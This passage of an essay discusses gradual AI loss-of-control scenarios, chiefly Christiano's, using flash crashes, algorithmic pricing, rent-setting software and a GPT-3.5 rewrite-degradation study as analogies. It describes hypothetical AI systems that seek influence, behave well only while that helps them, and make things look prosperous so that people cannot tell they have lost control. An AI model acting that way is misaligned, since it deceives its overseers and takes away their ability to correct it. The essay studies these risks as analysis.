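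Christiano's second scenario describes what might happen without such outsiders. Some AI systems seek influence and behave well while that helps them gain it. A war or a natural disaster then causes several automated systems to fail, and each failure makes others more likely. This resembles a liquidity cascade, except that people depend too heavily on the failing systems to replace them. The scenario also requires AI systems that pursue influence for themselves, which no trading or pricing episode involved.

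*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, identifies a common assumption that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people may object long before the process is complete. New York, for example, banned rent-setting algorithms after landlords had used them for years. Christiano's reply to this kind of objection is that countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. This is plausible for a country acting alone, but much less so if the main rivals agree on limits.

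### Slow harm without a reference price

A slow loss of control would be harder to detect than a crash. Hammond and colleagues showed how small errors can accumulate by having GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly. After each rewrite, they asked it the same ten factual questions about each article. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite removed only about 6% of the remaining correct answers.

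A reader who compared the eighth version with the seventh might find little wrong. The researchers could measure the decline because they had the original articles. Similarly, economists could detect higher margins at German petrol stations because they had price records from before the software became available.

There is no such record for human control, and no equation gives the normal amount of influence that people should have over a company or a state. The available indicators can also become unreliable. In Christiano's scenario, looking prosperous is one of the systems' goals, so rising wealth on paper would not prove that people were still in charge. By contrast, neither seller of the fly book had any reason to make its $23.7 million price look normal.

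The people best able to stop a gradual loss of control might also be benefiting from it. Both booksellers would have been glad to correct their prices, and the exchanges wanted the flash crash to end. Landlords had much less reason to object to higher rents, so the lawsuits came from renters and governments. In an economy of AI agents, a shareholder's savings could grow while their vote as a citizen counts for less. Christiano expects people to actually get richer for a while, and informed observers to disagree about whether anything is wrong.

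Slowness also helps, because a process that takes decades leaves time for research, elections and lawsuits, none of which could have helped during the flash crash. People can also test some forms of control. A company could switch off its agents for one working day a year, about 0.4% of its working time, to see whether its staff can still run the business. But a competitor that skipped the test would save money, and the test would cost more each year as fewer employees remembered how to do the work.

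Earlier failures may not provide enough warning. Exchanges changed their rules in 2010 because the crash frightened people, and they had the chance to do so because the markets survived it. Christiano suggests that if people become good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one before an irreversible one.
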